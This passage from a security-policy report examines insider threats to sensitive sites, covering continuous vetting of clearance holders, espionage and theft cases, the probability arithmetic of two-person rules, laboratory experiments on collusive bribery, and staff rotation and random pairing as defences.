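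None of these figures measures how many bribed or coerced workers the system has caught, because an alert about an unpaid loan counts the same as one about a payment from a foreign spy. In September 2026, contractors asked DCSA for better figures, and an official replied that the agency was collecting more information on how it resolves alerts (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*).

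### What workers must report themselves

Clearance holders must also report certain events themselves. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, a government-wide rule that took effect in 2017, covers among other things:

- unofficial foreign travel, normally in advance;
- contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service, and close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals;
- attempts to obtain classified information from them by blackmail, coercion or enticement;
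- bankruptcy, or any debt more than 120 days overdue;
- for people with Top Secret clearances, foreign bank accounts and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance.

They must also report a colleague's unexplained wealth or excessive debt. Jones finds nothing in the 2026 changes that removes these duties.

A worker who has taken a bribe is unlikely to report it. The duty to report is more useful to someone who has received an offer or a threat and has not yet given in, because it gives them a recognised way to ask for help. But the rule on blackmail and coercion was written to protect information, so it does not clearly cover a threat meant to make an operator close a valve, though other workplace rules may.

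### Debt, unexplained wealth and changed conduct

Employers can look for three warning signs. Debt may show that a worker is vulnerable before anyone offers a bribe, and unexplained wealth may mean the worker has already taken one. Sudden anxiety, secrecy or unusual working hours may mean the worker is acting under threat, although illness or grief can cause the same changes.

| Source | Debt | Unexplained wealth | Changed conduct |
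|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reports | Loans and missed payments | Only indirectly, if a debt suddenly disappears | No |
| Bank reports to FinCEN | No | Large cash transactions and suspicious transfers | No |
| Public records | Bankruptcies and court judgments | Houses and other registered property | Occasionally, such as a divorce |
| Criminal records | No | No | Only after an arrest or charge |
| Travel records | No | Rarely | Unreported trips |
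| Public social media posts | Rarely | Purchases the worker shows off | Sometimes |
| Self-reporting | If the worker is honest | If the worker is honest | If the worker feels safe enough |
| Colleagues and supervisors | If the worker mentions it | Visible spending | Often, if they pay attention |

Credit reports are the best source on debt, but they do not list a person's salary, savings or gifts. If a worker uses a bribe to pay off a credit card, the worker's credit report improves. Bank reports and property records are more likely to reveal the money, but someone still has to compare it with what the worker earns. Employers depend almost entirely on other people to notice changes in a worker's conduct.

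### Aldrich Ames and three cheaper recruits

Aldrich Ames showed both financial signals, debt and unexplained wealth. He owed about $46,000 after a divorce when he began selling CIA secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. His salary never exceeded $70,000, but he drove a Jaguar and bought a $540,000 house without a mortgage in 1989. A colleague reported his spending that November. CIA investigators confirmed the house purchase and found bank reports of three large cash transactions.

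Ames had told people that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia, and the CIA's inquiries there seemed to support his account. In 1991 he passed a polygraph for the second time since he began spying. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994, more than four years after his colleague's warning.

Automated checks would probably have flagged Aldrich Ames's early cash deposits well before a colleague raised concerns about him. But the CIA already had strong evidence by 1990 and still moved slowly, and a modern reviewer could also accept his story that the money came from his wife's rich family. After the case, Congress required people with access to classified information to consent to government searches of their financial records, which removed one obstacle to checking such a story.

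Recent cases involve much less money. Three American service members sold military information to people working for China or, in the Army case, to a buyer whom prosecutors believed to have links to its government:

| Person | Approximate payments | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | $2.5 million | 1985–94 | $24,000 |
| Korbein Schultz, Army | $42,000 | 2022–24 | $1,900 |
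| Wenheng Zhao, Navy | $14,866 | 2021–23 | $700 |
| Jinchao Wei, Navy | $12,000 | 2022–23 | $670 |

All three service members held clearances and received most or all of their money after October 2021, when the Pentagon announced that it had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting (Federal Times, 2021). In their announcements, prosecutors did not credit an automated alert with exposing any of the three, but they seldom explain in such announcements how an investigation began.

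Zhao received the money in at least 14 payments, averaging about $1,060. At the time, banks generally had to report cash transactions above $10,000 and suspicious activity of $5,000 or more. Zhao's typical payment was well below both thresholds and could easily have passed for income from a part-time job.

A colleague could have warned the Navy about Wei earlier than any financial record would have. Wei told a friend in the Navy that he thought he was dealing with Chinese intelligence, and the friend advised him to delete the contact. Wei moved the conversation to another encrypted app instead. If either of them had reported the approach, the Navy could have stopped Wei before he had sent much.

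### Payments and threats that leave little trace

A careful briber can avoid giving a worker money that anyone will notice. The Soviets told Ames they had set aside about $2 million for him in Moscow, on top of what they paid him. The Soviets and then the Russians gave the FBI officer Robert Hanssen cash and diamonds, and told him more money was waiting in a Moscow bank. No American credit report would have shown the deferred money or the diamonds.

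Cryptocurrency makes bribes easier to hide. A worker can keep it in a wallet that no bank controls, and may attract no attention until converting it into dollars. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer with a Top Secret clearance, received $100,000 in cryptocurrency in 2021 for information about submarine reactors. The FBI knew about every payment, but only because its agents were posing as the buyers. It had learned of his offer from the foreign country he first approached, not from his finances.

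A favour may involve no payment to the worker. Somebody could offer the worker's son a job or pay for a parent's medical treatment abroad. Investigators could find the benefit if they knew whom to ask, but an automated search under the worker's name probably would not find it.

Threats are harder still to detect. The gang that held the families of the two Northern Bank officials did not need to pay them, and the whole crime took about a day, so even the fastest record check would have found nothing in time. Blackmail for money sometimes leaves a trace because the victim borrows to pay, but the amounts can be small. In 2018 Navy investigators reported that prisoners in South Carolina had extorted more than $560,000 from 442 service members by threatening to expose them over intimate pictures, an average of less than $1,300 each. A blackmailer who wants the victim to leave a door open does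 not need to demand money, so there may be no financial trace at all.

### Jack Teixeira's colleagues

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of pages of classified material online in 2022 and 2023. He seems to have wanted to impress people in his chat group, and prosecutors did not allege that anyone paid him. Checks of his bank account or credit would therefore not have exposed the leaks.

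Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw warning signs. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. The next month they ordered him to stop digging into intelligence that his job did not require. In January 2023 another colleague saw him viewing such material again. He kept his access until the FBI arrested him in April.

The Air Force's inspector general later found that some members of the unit had known of as many as four suspicious incidents. A few had deliberately withheld some of what they knew from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. An automated alert would avoid this problem because it does not depend on a colleague's willingness to report. But credit, travel and arrest records could not have shown what Teixeira was reading, while logs of his computer use could have, if someone had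 compared them with the needs of his job.

### The case for monitoring

The best evidence for continuous vetting is that it helps employers learn about problems sooner. According to Federal Times, in 2021 it flagged a clearance holder who was wanted for attempted murder and whose next scheduled investigation was five and a half years away. DCSA's director at the time said a drunk-driving charge would appear the next day (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

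DCSA estimates that it now identifies problems an average of three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. The three-year estimate is plausible. Jones gives six years as the recent interval between investigations for Top Secret clearances, and if a problem arises at a random time in that cycle, the next investigation is three years away on average. The same reasoning gives five years for the ten-year cycle that applied to Secret clearances, so the seven-year estimate looks high unless the old investigations were often late.

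Earlier detection matters most for debt. An employer who learns of a missed payment a few months later can help the worker arrange repayment before a briber offers to clear the debt. DCSA says it works with people to resolve such problems. It's unclear how often this prevents a bribe, because a worker who no longer needs the money may never learn that anyone planned to offer it.

Monitoring may also deter people from accepting large payments. A worker who knows that banks report big cash deposits has to take less, wait longer or hide the money, all of which make a bribe less attractive. The small sums paid to Zhao and Wei are consistent with this, but it could equally be that the buyers did not need to offer more. The evidence that drug testing deters drug use is much stronger than any evidence that financial monitoring deters bribery.

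### The objections

Most alerts are minor. According to Jamison, the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in its latest reported quarter and classed 92 percent as low-risk, 6 percent as medium-risk and 2 percent as high-risk. The department's total is far higher than the totals for the whole government given above, so it presumably counts many matches that others filter out. The high-risk alerts alone would number about 10,000 in three months. Most of these probably have nothing to do with bribery because bribed workers are rare, just as most people who fail a lie detector test are not spies because spies are rare.

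Mistakes harm the workers concerned. Contractors say that unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new jobs. According to the NISPPAC minutes, a Defense Department appeals office reviewed 1,024 formal statements of reasons for denying or revoking clearances over a year and rejected 90, or about 9 percent, as factually or legally inaccurate. Not all of these statements originated in automated alerts, but the rejections show that independent review catches errors that would otherwise count against people.

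Continuous vetting also intrudes on privacy. It can cover finances, travel and, according to Nextgov's *DOD Now Continuously Monitoring Clearance Holders’ Credit and Criminal Records* (2021), public social media posts and other online activity. Workers have to accept this to keep their jobs, so their consent is not entirely free.

The collected records can help an attacker. Czyz notes that two cyberattacks in 2015 compromised government systems holding vetting files on more than 22 million people. Files like these can reveal who has debts, relatives abroad or a history of drinking. A foreign intelligence service could use them to choose whom to bribe or threaten, and an AI could search them much faster than human analysts.

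Workers who fear losing their jobs may also hide problems. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 American pilots by William Hoffman and colleagues, 56 percent said they had avoided health care or concealed something about their health because they worried about their medical certificates. The true share may be lower because the pilots volunteered for the survey. Clearance holders have a similar reason to stay silent about drinking, depression or debt. Their fear is often exaggerated, since 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the NISPPAC minutes.

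This matters most for a worker under threat, who may be the only person able to warn the employer in time. Threatened workers would have a stronger reason to come forward if the PRP let them report confidentially, as victims of sexual assault already can, and promised that they could return to duty once they were safe.

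## How much safety does a second person add?

Record checks can miss a small bribe or a threat, which may leave a worker's partner as the only safeguard. How much the partner helps depends mainly on whether the two tend to fail together. A second person can make harm a hundred times less likely if they fail independently, but may add nothing if one cause affects both. In some experiments, pairs behaved worse than people deciding alone.

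### The arithmetic

Suppose each person has a probability p of being compromised, meaning that they would commit a harmful act or let a partner commit it. If the two are independent, the probability that both are compromised is p². At p = 1 percent, that is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for someone working alone.

Colleagues are rarely so independent. The correlation between them, r, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always either both compromised or both honest. It measures how far the chance of joint failure exceeds p², as a fraction of the largest possible excess, which is p(1 − p). Rearranging that definition gives:

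P(both compromised) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 1 percent and r at 0.1, the result is 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900.

| Correlation (r) | Chance that both are compromised | Improvement over one person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 900 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 200 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | None |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of a second person. If two colleagues each have a 1 percent chance of being compromised, and the risks are independent, the chance that one is compromised stays at 1 percent when the other is. With a correlation of 0.1, it rises to about 11 percent.

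Correlation also limits what better screening can achieve. Suppose an employer cuts p from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the partners' failures are independent, the chance of joint failure falls a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. At r = 0.1, it falls only about elevenfold, to roughly 1 in 9,900. An employer that already screens well may therefore gain more by making partners less alike than by screening harder.

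These values are illustrative. Sabotage is too rare for anyone to have measured p or r reliably among missile crews or plant operators.

### A bribery experiment with two officials

Advisers on corruption often recommend a two-person rule, which they call the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants in Munich. Each played a briber or an official in a game of ten rounds:

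1. The briber had 12 units of money and could offer any whole number of them. The experimenter tripled the offer, to reflect the idea that money matters more to a poorly paid official than to a rich client.
2. The official accepted or rejected the offer. An official who rejected it kept the original sum, and the rest went to the public.
3. An official who accepted then chose whether to deliver a favour. Delivering it earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. An official who did nothing kept the bribe, and the public lost only 4 units.

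In some sessions the "public" was four other participants, and in others it was a donation to Doctors Without Borders. A deal counted as corrupt only if the official took the money and delivered the favour. Since the official got the money before delivering the favour, the briber had to rely on trust and on the official's hope of more bribes in later rounds.

Some bribers faced one official and others faced two. Paired officials first chose separately between the honest and corrupt options. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The honest choice stood if they never agreed, so either official could veto a deal.

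The pairs were paid under two schemes. In the first, each official received as much as a lone official would have from the same bribe, which isolated the effect of deciding together. In the second, the officials split both the bribe and the cost of the favour, as real accomplices might, but they dealt with two bribers in each round.

| | One official | Two officials, each paid in full | Two officials, splitting the bribe |
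|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt deals, as a share of all possible deals | 25% | 47% | 42% |
| Average bribe offered | 3.2 units | 3.6 units | 4.2 units |
| Initial disagreements that ended in a corrupt deal | – | 73% | 53% |

If one official agrees to a corrupt deal 25 percent of the time, two officials deciding independently should both agree about 6 percent of the time, and two who always made the same choice should both agree 25 percent of the time. The pairs agreed more than 25 percent of the time, so correlation alone cannot explain the result. Having a partner must have made the officials more willing to be corrupt.

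The discussions help to explain why. The official who wanted the deal usually persuaded the one who did not. If the veto had taken effect at the first disagreement, the pairs would have completed 24 and 22 percent of deals, close to the rate for lone officials. Schikora sorted 132 statements from the messages and found that only about 12 percent mentioned the harm to others. When someone did raise it, the conversation usually turned to the money they could make by cooperating, and 82 percent of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

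Pairs were also shrewder than individuals, tending to refuse small bribes, apparently to get bigger ones later, and to reward large ones. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 2 units succeeded 15 percent of the time with a lone official and 9 percent with a fully paid pair. For a bribe of 9 units, the figures were 64 and 89 percent.

The experiment differed from work at a missile base in several ways. The participants were anonymous, so nobody risked their reputation. They kept the same partners for all ten rounds, which gave them time to build trust, although real crews may also work together for months. The largest bribe was worth 60 euro cents before it was tripled. Nobody faced punishment, and the instructions did not mention bribery. An official who objected could block a deal but not report the partner, whereas a technician in a no-lone zone must report a violation. The experiment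 is good evidence that a veto can fail when the partners can discuss a shared profit, but it does not show how often trained staff would agree to sabotage.

### Does it matter whether the partners can talk?

Other bribery experiments have produced mixed results. In a 2015 study by Björn Frank and colleagues, reviewed in *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024), groups of three acted as both bribers and officials. The groups offered more bribes than individuals did and were more likely to accept them. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), two bribers had to agree before offering a bribe. This made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

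One difference is that Frank's groups and Schikora's officials could talk to each other, while the paired bribers could not. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested whether this mattered. Two officials each had to accept a bribe for it to succeed, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first:

| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
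| Bribes that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Correlation implied by the formula | 0 | About 0.6 |

Talking barely changed how many officials accepted. It mainly made partners more likely to accept together or refuse together. The correlation between their choices therefore rose while p stayed nearly the same, whereas in Schikora's experiment both rose.

Horten's study is weak evidence, though. It was a student's seminar project in which participants played for snacks and the harm to society was tearing up a sheet of blank paper. The statistical test also seems to have treated each bribe as a separate observation, although the same people made decisions over several rounds.

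Even without a conversation, sharing a decision may make corruption easier. Verbel compared a game in which an official could accept a bribe from a citizen with one in which the official could take the money alone. The gains and losses were identical, but participants were 9 percentage points more likely to accept the bribe than to take the money alone. Verbel attributes this to shared responsibility. However, neither the citizen nor the official had the job of watching the other.

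### Partners who lie together

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) used a simpler game to study joint dishonesty. The first player privately rolled a die and reported the number. The second saw that report, then did the same. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Otherwise, they got nothing. Each pair played 20 times.

Honest players should match about 17 percent of the time. The pairs reported matches 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who rolled and reported both numbers alone. When the second player received €1 regardless of the result, the rate fell to about 42 percent. A partner with nothing to gain was a better check, though still far from reliable.

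The players also influenced each other. All five second players whose partner always reported a six always claimed a match, compared with only five of the other fifteen, a correlation of about 0.58. In another experiment, run in Britain by the same researchers, the figures were five of seven and seven of 33, a correlation of about 0.42. If nuclear technicians were as closely correlated as these players, a second person would only about halve the risk at p = 1 percent.

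Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the study in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and stressed that context matters. FORRT's replication database, under *The collaborative roots of corruption*, classes the outcome as mixed.

Broader evidence supports the finding that partners influence each other. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 123 experimental treatments and 10,923 participants. In repeated games, people lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as the game went on. Lying was also more common when more money was at stake and when groups were younger or included more men, which is a concern for military units made up largely of young men.

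But Leib and colleagues also found that people lied less outside the laboratory and when lying would hurt others. Sabotaging a power station would hurt many people, so the experiments probably overstate how readily a worker would join in. The experiments also gave every participant an easy chance to cheat, whereas most workers never receive an offer from a saboteur.

### One threat against both people

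Threats can make the failures of honest people very highly correlated, as in the Northern Bank robbery of 2004. According to Pedersen, the two officials whose families the gang had seized went to work as usual and stayed until the other employees left at six. Each could have warned a colleague at any time, but the threat to their families gave both the same reason to stay silent.

At the Brink's-Mat warehouse in 1983, the robbers also threatened both of the guards they needed to open the vault, pouring a flammable liquid over them. An adversary who knows about a two-person rule can therefore make both people fail together by threatening both. A second person still makes the crime harder and riskier, even if that person doesn't resist once threatened. The Northern Bank gang had to control two households at once, which took more people and gave neighbours and police more chances to notice something.

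### Habits that a whole unit shares

People who work in the same unit may also fail together because they have picked up the same bad habits. Suppose that nine bases have no compromised staff and that one in ten people at a tenth base of the same size is compromised. The average across all ten bases is 1 percent. Even if partners at the tenth base are independent of each other, the chance that a randomly chosen pair from the whole force is compromised is:

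0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is 1 in 1,000, ten times the figure p² would give for an average of 1 percent. The calculation assumes one bad unit and doesn't require a conspiracy.

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test, some by text message. By the end of the month it had implicated 92 of about 190 launch officers, including some who had known about the cheating but not reported it. If the base had paired its officers at random, about 23 percent of the crews would have had two implicated members.

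The pass mark was 90 percent, but many officers believed they needed perfect scores to win promotion. This pressure gave honest and dishonest officers alike a reason to help each other. Investigators discovered the cheating by chance while looking into illegal drug use, so officers across much of the unit had failed in their duty to report colleagues. Nobody tried to misuse a missile, and an officer who cheats on a test may still refuse an unlawful launch. But a crew member who has kept quiet about a partner's cheating may find it harder to report the next offence.

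A drug ring at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming involved some of the people who guarded its nuclear missiles. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen and that courts-martial had convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. The airmen denied taking it on duty. The Pentagon had dropped LSD from its routine drug tests in 2006 because few people tested positive, so the tests would have missed LSD use by any of the guards. Guards who bought drugs from one another also had reason not to report one another, and anyone who learned of the ring could have blackmailed several of them.

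### Trusting the other person's check

Two honest people can both miss an error if each relies on the other to check. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Louisiana. All the missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The crews who took the missiles from storage, moved them and loaded them all missed the mistake. The bomber's navigator inspected only the side with the dummy warheads.

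The six warheads went without their required special protection for about 36 hours, until airmen in Louisiana noticed them. The extra people in the chain had helped little, because each group assumed the missiles it received were harmless. The first missed check also weakened the later safeguards, since people don't apply the two-person rule to a weapon they all believe is a dummy.

*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes the same problem between two American fighter pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm independently what kind of helicopters the first had seen, but he could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them properly.

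The political scientist Scott Sagan, Bunn's co-author on insider threats, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. His argument covers three ways in which extra people can backfire:

- **Common-mode error:** the extra people share a weakness with the others or introduce a new one. An additional guard may turn out to be an insider.
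- **Social shirking:** each person makes less effort because someone else is also responsible.
- **Overcompensation:** an organisation that feels safer takes greater risks.

The Minot incident was mainly a case of shirking, though the crews may not have been lazy. Someone who believes that three other crews will check a missile has less reason to spend time checking it.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanisms are coherent, but not how strong they are at a real plant.

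In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn accepted that extra security could have harmful side effects, such as weakening guards' sense that they are valued members of a team. He cited some evidence of this at American nuclear plants after 2001. But he argued that these effects are only a reason to plan guard numbers carefully, and that hiring more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. That seems right, since how much extra people help depends on how likely they are to notice something wrong and act on it.

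### When two people are safer than one

The basic formula assumes that an honest partner always stops a harmful act. To drop that assumption, let m be the chance that an honest partner misses the act or fails to stop it. The total risk is then:

P(harm) = P(both compromised) + m × P(exactly one compromised)

With p at 1 percent and r at 0.1, exactly one member of the pair is compromised about 1.8 percent of the time. The risk depends heavily on the partner's attention:

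| Chance that an honest partner fails to stop the act | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 1 in 900 |
| 10% | About 1 in 350 |
| 50% | 1 in 100, the same as one person alone |
| 80% | About 1 in 65 |

The break-even point is 50 percent for any value of p and any correlation below 1. Admitting a second person doubles the expected number of compromised people near the asset, so the rule reduces risk only if honest partners stop more than half of the attempts. A partner who does not understand the work, or who stays in another part of the room, may not stop that many.

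This calculation applies when the rule gives access to somebody who would not otherwise have it. If both workers could already enter alone, as many can at an American reactor, pairing them adds no new insider, and even a fairly inattentive partner would reduce the risk. A rule requiring pairs is therefore more likely to help if the employer chooses the second person from staff who already have access.

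Schikora's result suggests that having a partner can also increase p itself. For rare acts such as sabotage, this need not cancel the benefit of a second person. If r is 0.1 and honest partners never miss anything, pairing people would have to raise p from 1 percent to more than 6 percent before two people became riskier than one. But if pairing doubled p to 2 percent and r was 0.5, close to the values in the dice games, the second person would add no safety, because the chance of joint failure would be about 1 in 98, compared with 1 in 100 for one person working alone.

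A second person most clearly adds safety when one worker has a private grudge and the other is alert, qualified and does not share it. The second person adds less when both could profit from the same bribe or already protect each other's secrets, and nothing when they share a plan, as the Surry trainees did. The benefit may also disappear if someone deceives both with the same false information. When an adversary targets the pair, the second person adds safety only if at least one of them is out of the adversary's reach or willing to refuse anyway.

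## Which arrangements make collusion harder?

An employer can make collusion between partners harder by controlling how long they stay together, who picks them, who employs them and what happens to the first one who reports the other. Experiments support rotating staff, and a large field trial supports not letting the people being inspected choose their inspector. Several other arrangements, including compulsory leave and duress signals, are based mainly on custom.

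### Rotating staff

Nobody can enforce a corrupt deal in court, so each side has to trust the other. Staff rotation is meant to separate people before that trust develops. The German federal government issued a directive in 1998 to rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption. Customs services move officials between offices for the same reason, according to U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*.

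Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea on students in Bonn, in a study that a journal published in 2004. One student played a firm and another an official. Each of the 30 rounds worked as follows:

1. The firm could offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. The official received three times whatever she accepted.
2. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk of exposure. If that happened, both players lost all their earnings and had to stop playing.
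3. The official then made either an honest decision or one that favoured the firm. The favour was worth 20 talers to the firm, but it cost the official 6 and each of the 16 other participants 3.

Eighteen pairs stayed together throughout. Another 54 students faced a randomly drawn partner in each round and could not tell who it was.

| | Fixed pairs | Random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
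| Decisions that favoured the firm | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Extra amount a firm offered after a favour, compared with after an honest decision | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |

The last row suggests why rotation worked. In a fixed pair, the firm could reward a helpful official in the next round, but under rotation the reward would probably go to somebody else. Officials under rotation were also less likely to return the favour when they received a bribe. The fixed pairs came from an experiment a few months earlier, so differences between the two groups of students may explain part of the gap.

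Later experiments found consistent effects of rotation on officials but not on bribers. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they faced strangers. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, where officials had committed themselves to repaying bribes, rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them. Employers can therefore expect rotation to make approaches fail more often, but not necessarily to reduce their number.

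All these experiments separated the briber from the official, whereas a two-person rule depends on two colleagues. An outside briber can telephone a guard at any post, so moving the guard helps only if it takes away the access the briber wants. Changing the guard's partner might instead break up the relationship between accomplices. Schikora kept his paired officials together for all ten rounds, so his experiment did not test whether new partners would have been more honest.

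Rotation costs money because staff must be trained to do more jobs. Partners also know each other less well. A 1994 review by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that 73 percent of the crew-related airline accidents for which it had data happened on the crew's first day together. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all flights had newly formed crews, but it is a reason for caution about rotation. A stranger is also less likely to notice that a colleague has become anxious or secretive, which is often the only sign of a threat.

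### Drawing pairs at random

If pairs rotate on a fixed schedule, a briber can still work out who will be on duty together. An employer can prevent this by choosing each pair at random and announcing it as late as possible, ideally at the start of the shift.

Suppose a site has 20 qualified staff and needs two of them on each shift. The number of possible pairs is:

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190

If each shift's pair is drawn at random from 20 operators, a briber who controls two of them will find them together on 1 shift in 190, on average. The briber would need to bribe 15 of the 20 to have a better than even chance of controlling both people on a chosen shift, and any of them might report the offer.

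This protection is easy to lose:

| Change to the arrangement | Chance that a given shift has both bribed people |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 190 |
| Five honest staff are on leave or in training | 1 in 105 |
| Every pair needs one of 5 supervisors and one of 15 technicians, and the briber controls one of each | 1 in 75 |
| The site has only six qualified staff | 1 in 15 |
| The site has only four qualified staff | 1 in 6 |
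| Either bribed worker can swap into the other's shift | About 1 in 5 |

Swapping does so much damage because the two colluders no longer need to be drawn together. If the draw picks either of them, as it does in 37 of the 190 possible pairs, the other can offer to take the partner's place. Employers would have to forbid swaps or redraw the whole pair whenever somebody drops out, which staff with children or second jobs would resent.

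Publishing the roster in advance makes collusion even easier. A briber can choose a date, see which two people are on duty and approach only them. If the briber already controls two workers, the roster shows when they will next work together, which gives the briber time to prepare.

Even a perfect draw only delays a patient briber. With one shift a day, the chance that the two bribed workers meet at least once in a year is:

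1 − (189/190)^365 ≈ 0.85

Random pairing is most useful against someone who needs the act done at a particular time, such as during a heatwave or a military crisis, and less useful against someone who can wait for any opportunity.

Late pairing should also make coercion harder. The Northern Bank gang seized the officials' families the night before the robbery, so it had to know by then whom to threaten. If the bank had chosen that day's keyholders in the morning from a group of ten, the gang would have had to hold many more households or guess which two to hold. This argument rests on one case, and nobody seems to have tested late pairing against real or simulated threats.

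Random pairing needs a large pool, which means giving more people access. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 4 percent in a staff of four and 18 percent in a staff of 20. The chance that both members of a randomly drawn pair are compromised is 1 in 10,000 in either case. Enlarging the pool makes it harder to target a pair but raises the chance that someone on the staff is compromised. A larger pool is therefore worthwhile only if the two-person rule actually stops people from acting alone.

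### Who picks and pays the checker

Whoever assigns the pairs becomes a target for bribery. A field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows the risk of letting the audited party choose its auditor. Factories there had to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The other factories continued as before. In the reformed group:

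- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid each auditor 45,000 rupees (about $960) per audit, enough to cover the cost of doing it properly;
- independent experts repeated the measurements after a random 20 percent of visits;
- in the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

The clearest results concern soot and dust from chimneys. Under the old system, 73 percent of auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, at three-quarters of it or more. When independent experts measured the same group of factories, only 19 percent of readings fell in that range. The researchers report this gap as about 60 percentage points, slightly more than these figures imply. In the reformed group, the figures were 39 percent for auditors and 14 percent for the experts, so auditors were still skewing their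 results, but much less. Factories in the reformed group also reduced their pollution.

Before the trial, Gujarat already had a rotation rule that barred audit firms from inspecting the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors needed a new certificate every two years. Neither measure had stopped auditors from reporting false readings, probably because the factory still chose the next auditor. This suggests that under a two-person rule, neither the workers nor a supervisor who could profit from a bad pairing should choose who works together.

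The researchers also tried sending government inspectors to some factories about four times a year instead of twice. The extra visits led to more citations but, in the preliminary analysis, no significant fall in pollution. Changing the auditors' incentives seems to have achieved more than adding inspections, although this may be because of what the regulator did with the findings.

The reforms were introduced together, so we cannot tell from the trial how much random assignment contributed. The back-checks or the better pay may have mattered more. Auditors also visit a factory for about a day at a time, so they have less chance to befriend the people there than guards have to befriend their partners.

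### Partners from separate organisations

Two people with different employers, managers and friends have fewer reasons to fail together, which lowers the correlation between them.

American casinos routinely pair people who have different jobs or employers. For *Preventing Insider Theft*, Bunn and Glynn (2013) interviewed security managers at several casinos and drug manufacturers about their safeguards. Under the casinos' "dual concurrence" rules, two people must agree before certain actions. A cashier and a security employee must both agree to enter the vault. When staff move cash or chips, the person handing them over and the person receiving them both sign for the amount. In the count room, the pair is typically a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission, who does not work for the casino.

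Casinos separate the people who watch the cameras from the security staff on the floor. The surveillance team has its own chain of command, which bypasses the casino's general manager in case the manager is stealing. Similarly, security staff at drug manufacturers' factories report to corporate headquarters instead of the head of the site.

The evidence for all this is professional opinion. Bunn and Glynn spoke to a small number of anonymous American managers and had no figures comparing theft with and without the safeguards. Casinos also tolerate losses that a nuclear plant could not. Managers said a cashier could probably take a few hundred dollars a day unnoticed.

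Two casino thefts show why pairing people with different jobs might make collusion harder, and where it fails. Three slot machine technicians at one Las Vegas casino stole an estimated $1 million or more by producing false jackpots together, according to ASIS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2009). Pairing one technician with another would not have prevented this. But one of Bunn and Glynn's interviewees described a cocktail waitress who helped a dealer steal chips. They had different jobs but were able to collude because they worked in the same room every night.

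A partner from another organisation may not understand the work well enough to spot a wrong act, so casinos require surveillance staff to know how to play every table game. Requiring partners to come from different organisations also reduces the number of possible pairs. With 20 staff split evenly between two organisations, there are 100 possible pairs instead of 190.

### The cockpit rule after Germanwings

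Airlines faced this problem of the less qualified outsider in 2015. On 24 March, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit to use the lavatory. Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain had an emergency code for the door, but Lubitz could override it from inside for five minutes at a time. The captain could not force the door open either, because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out.

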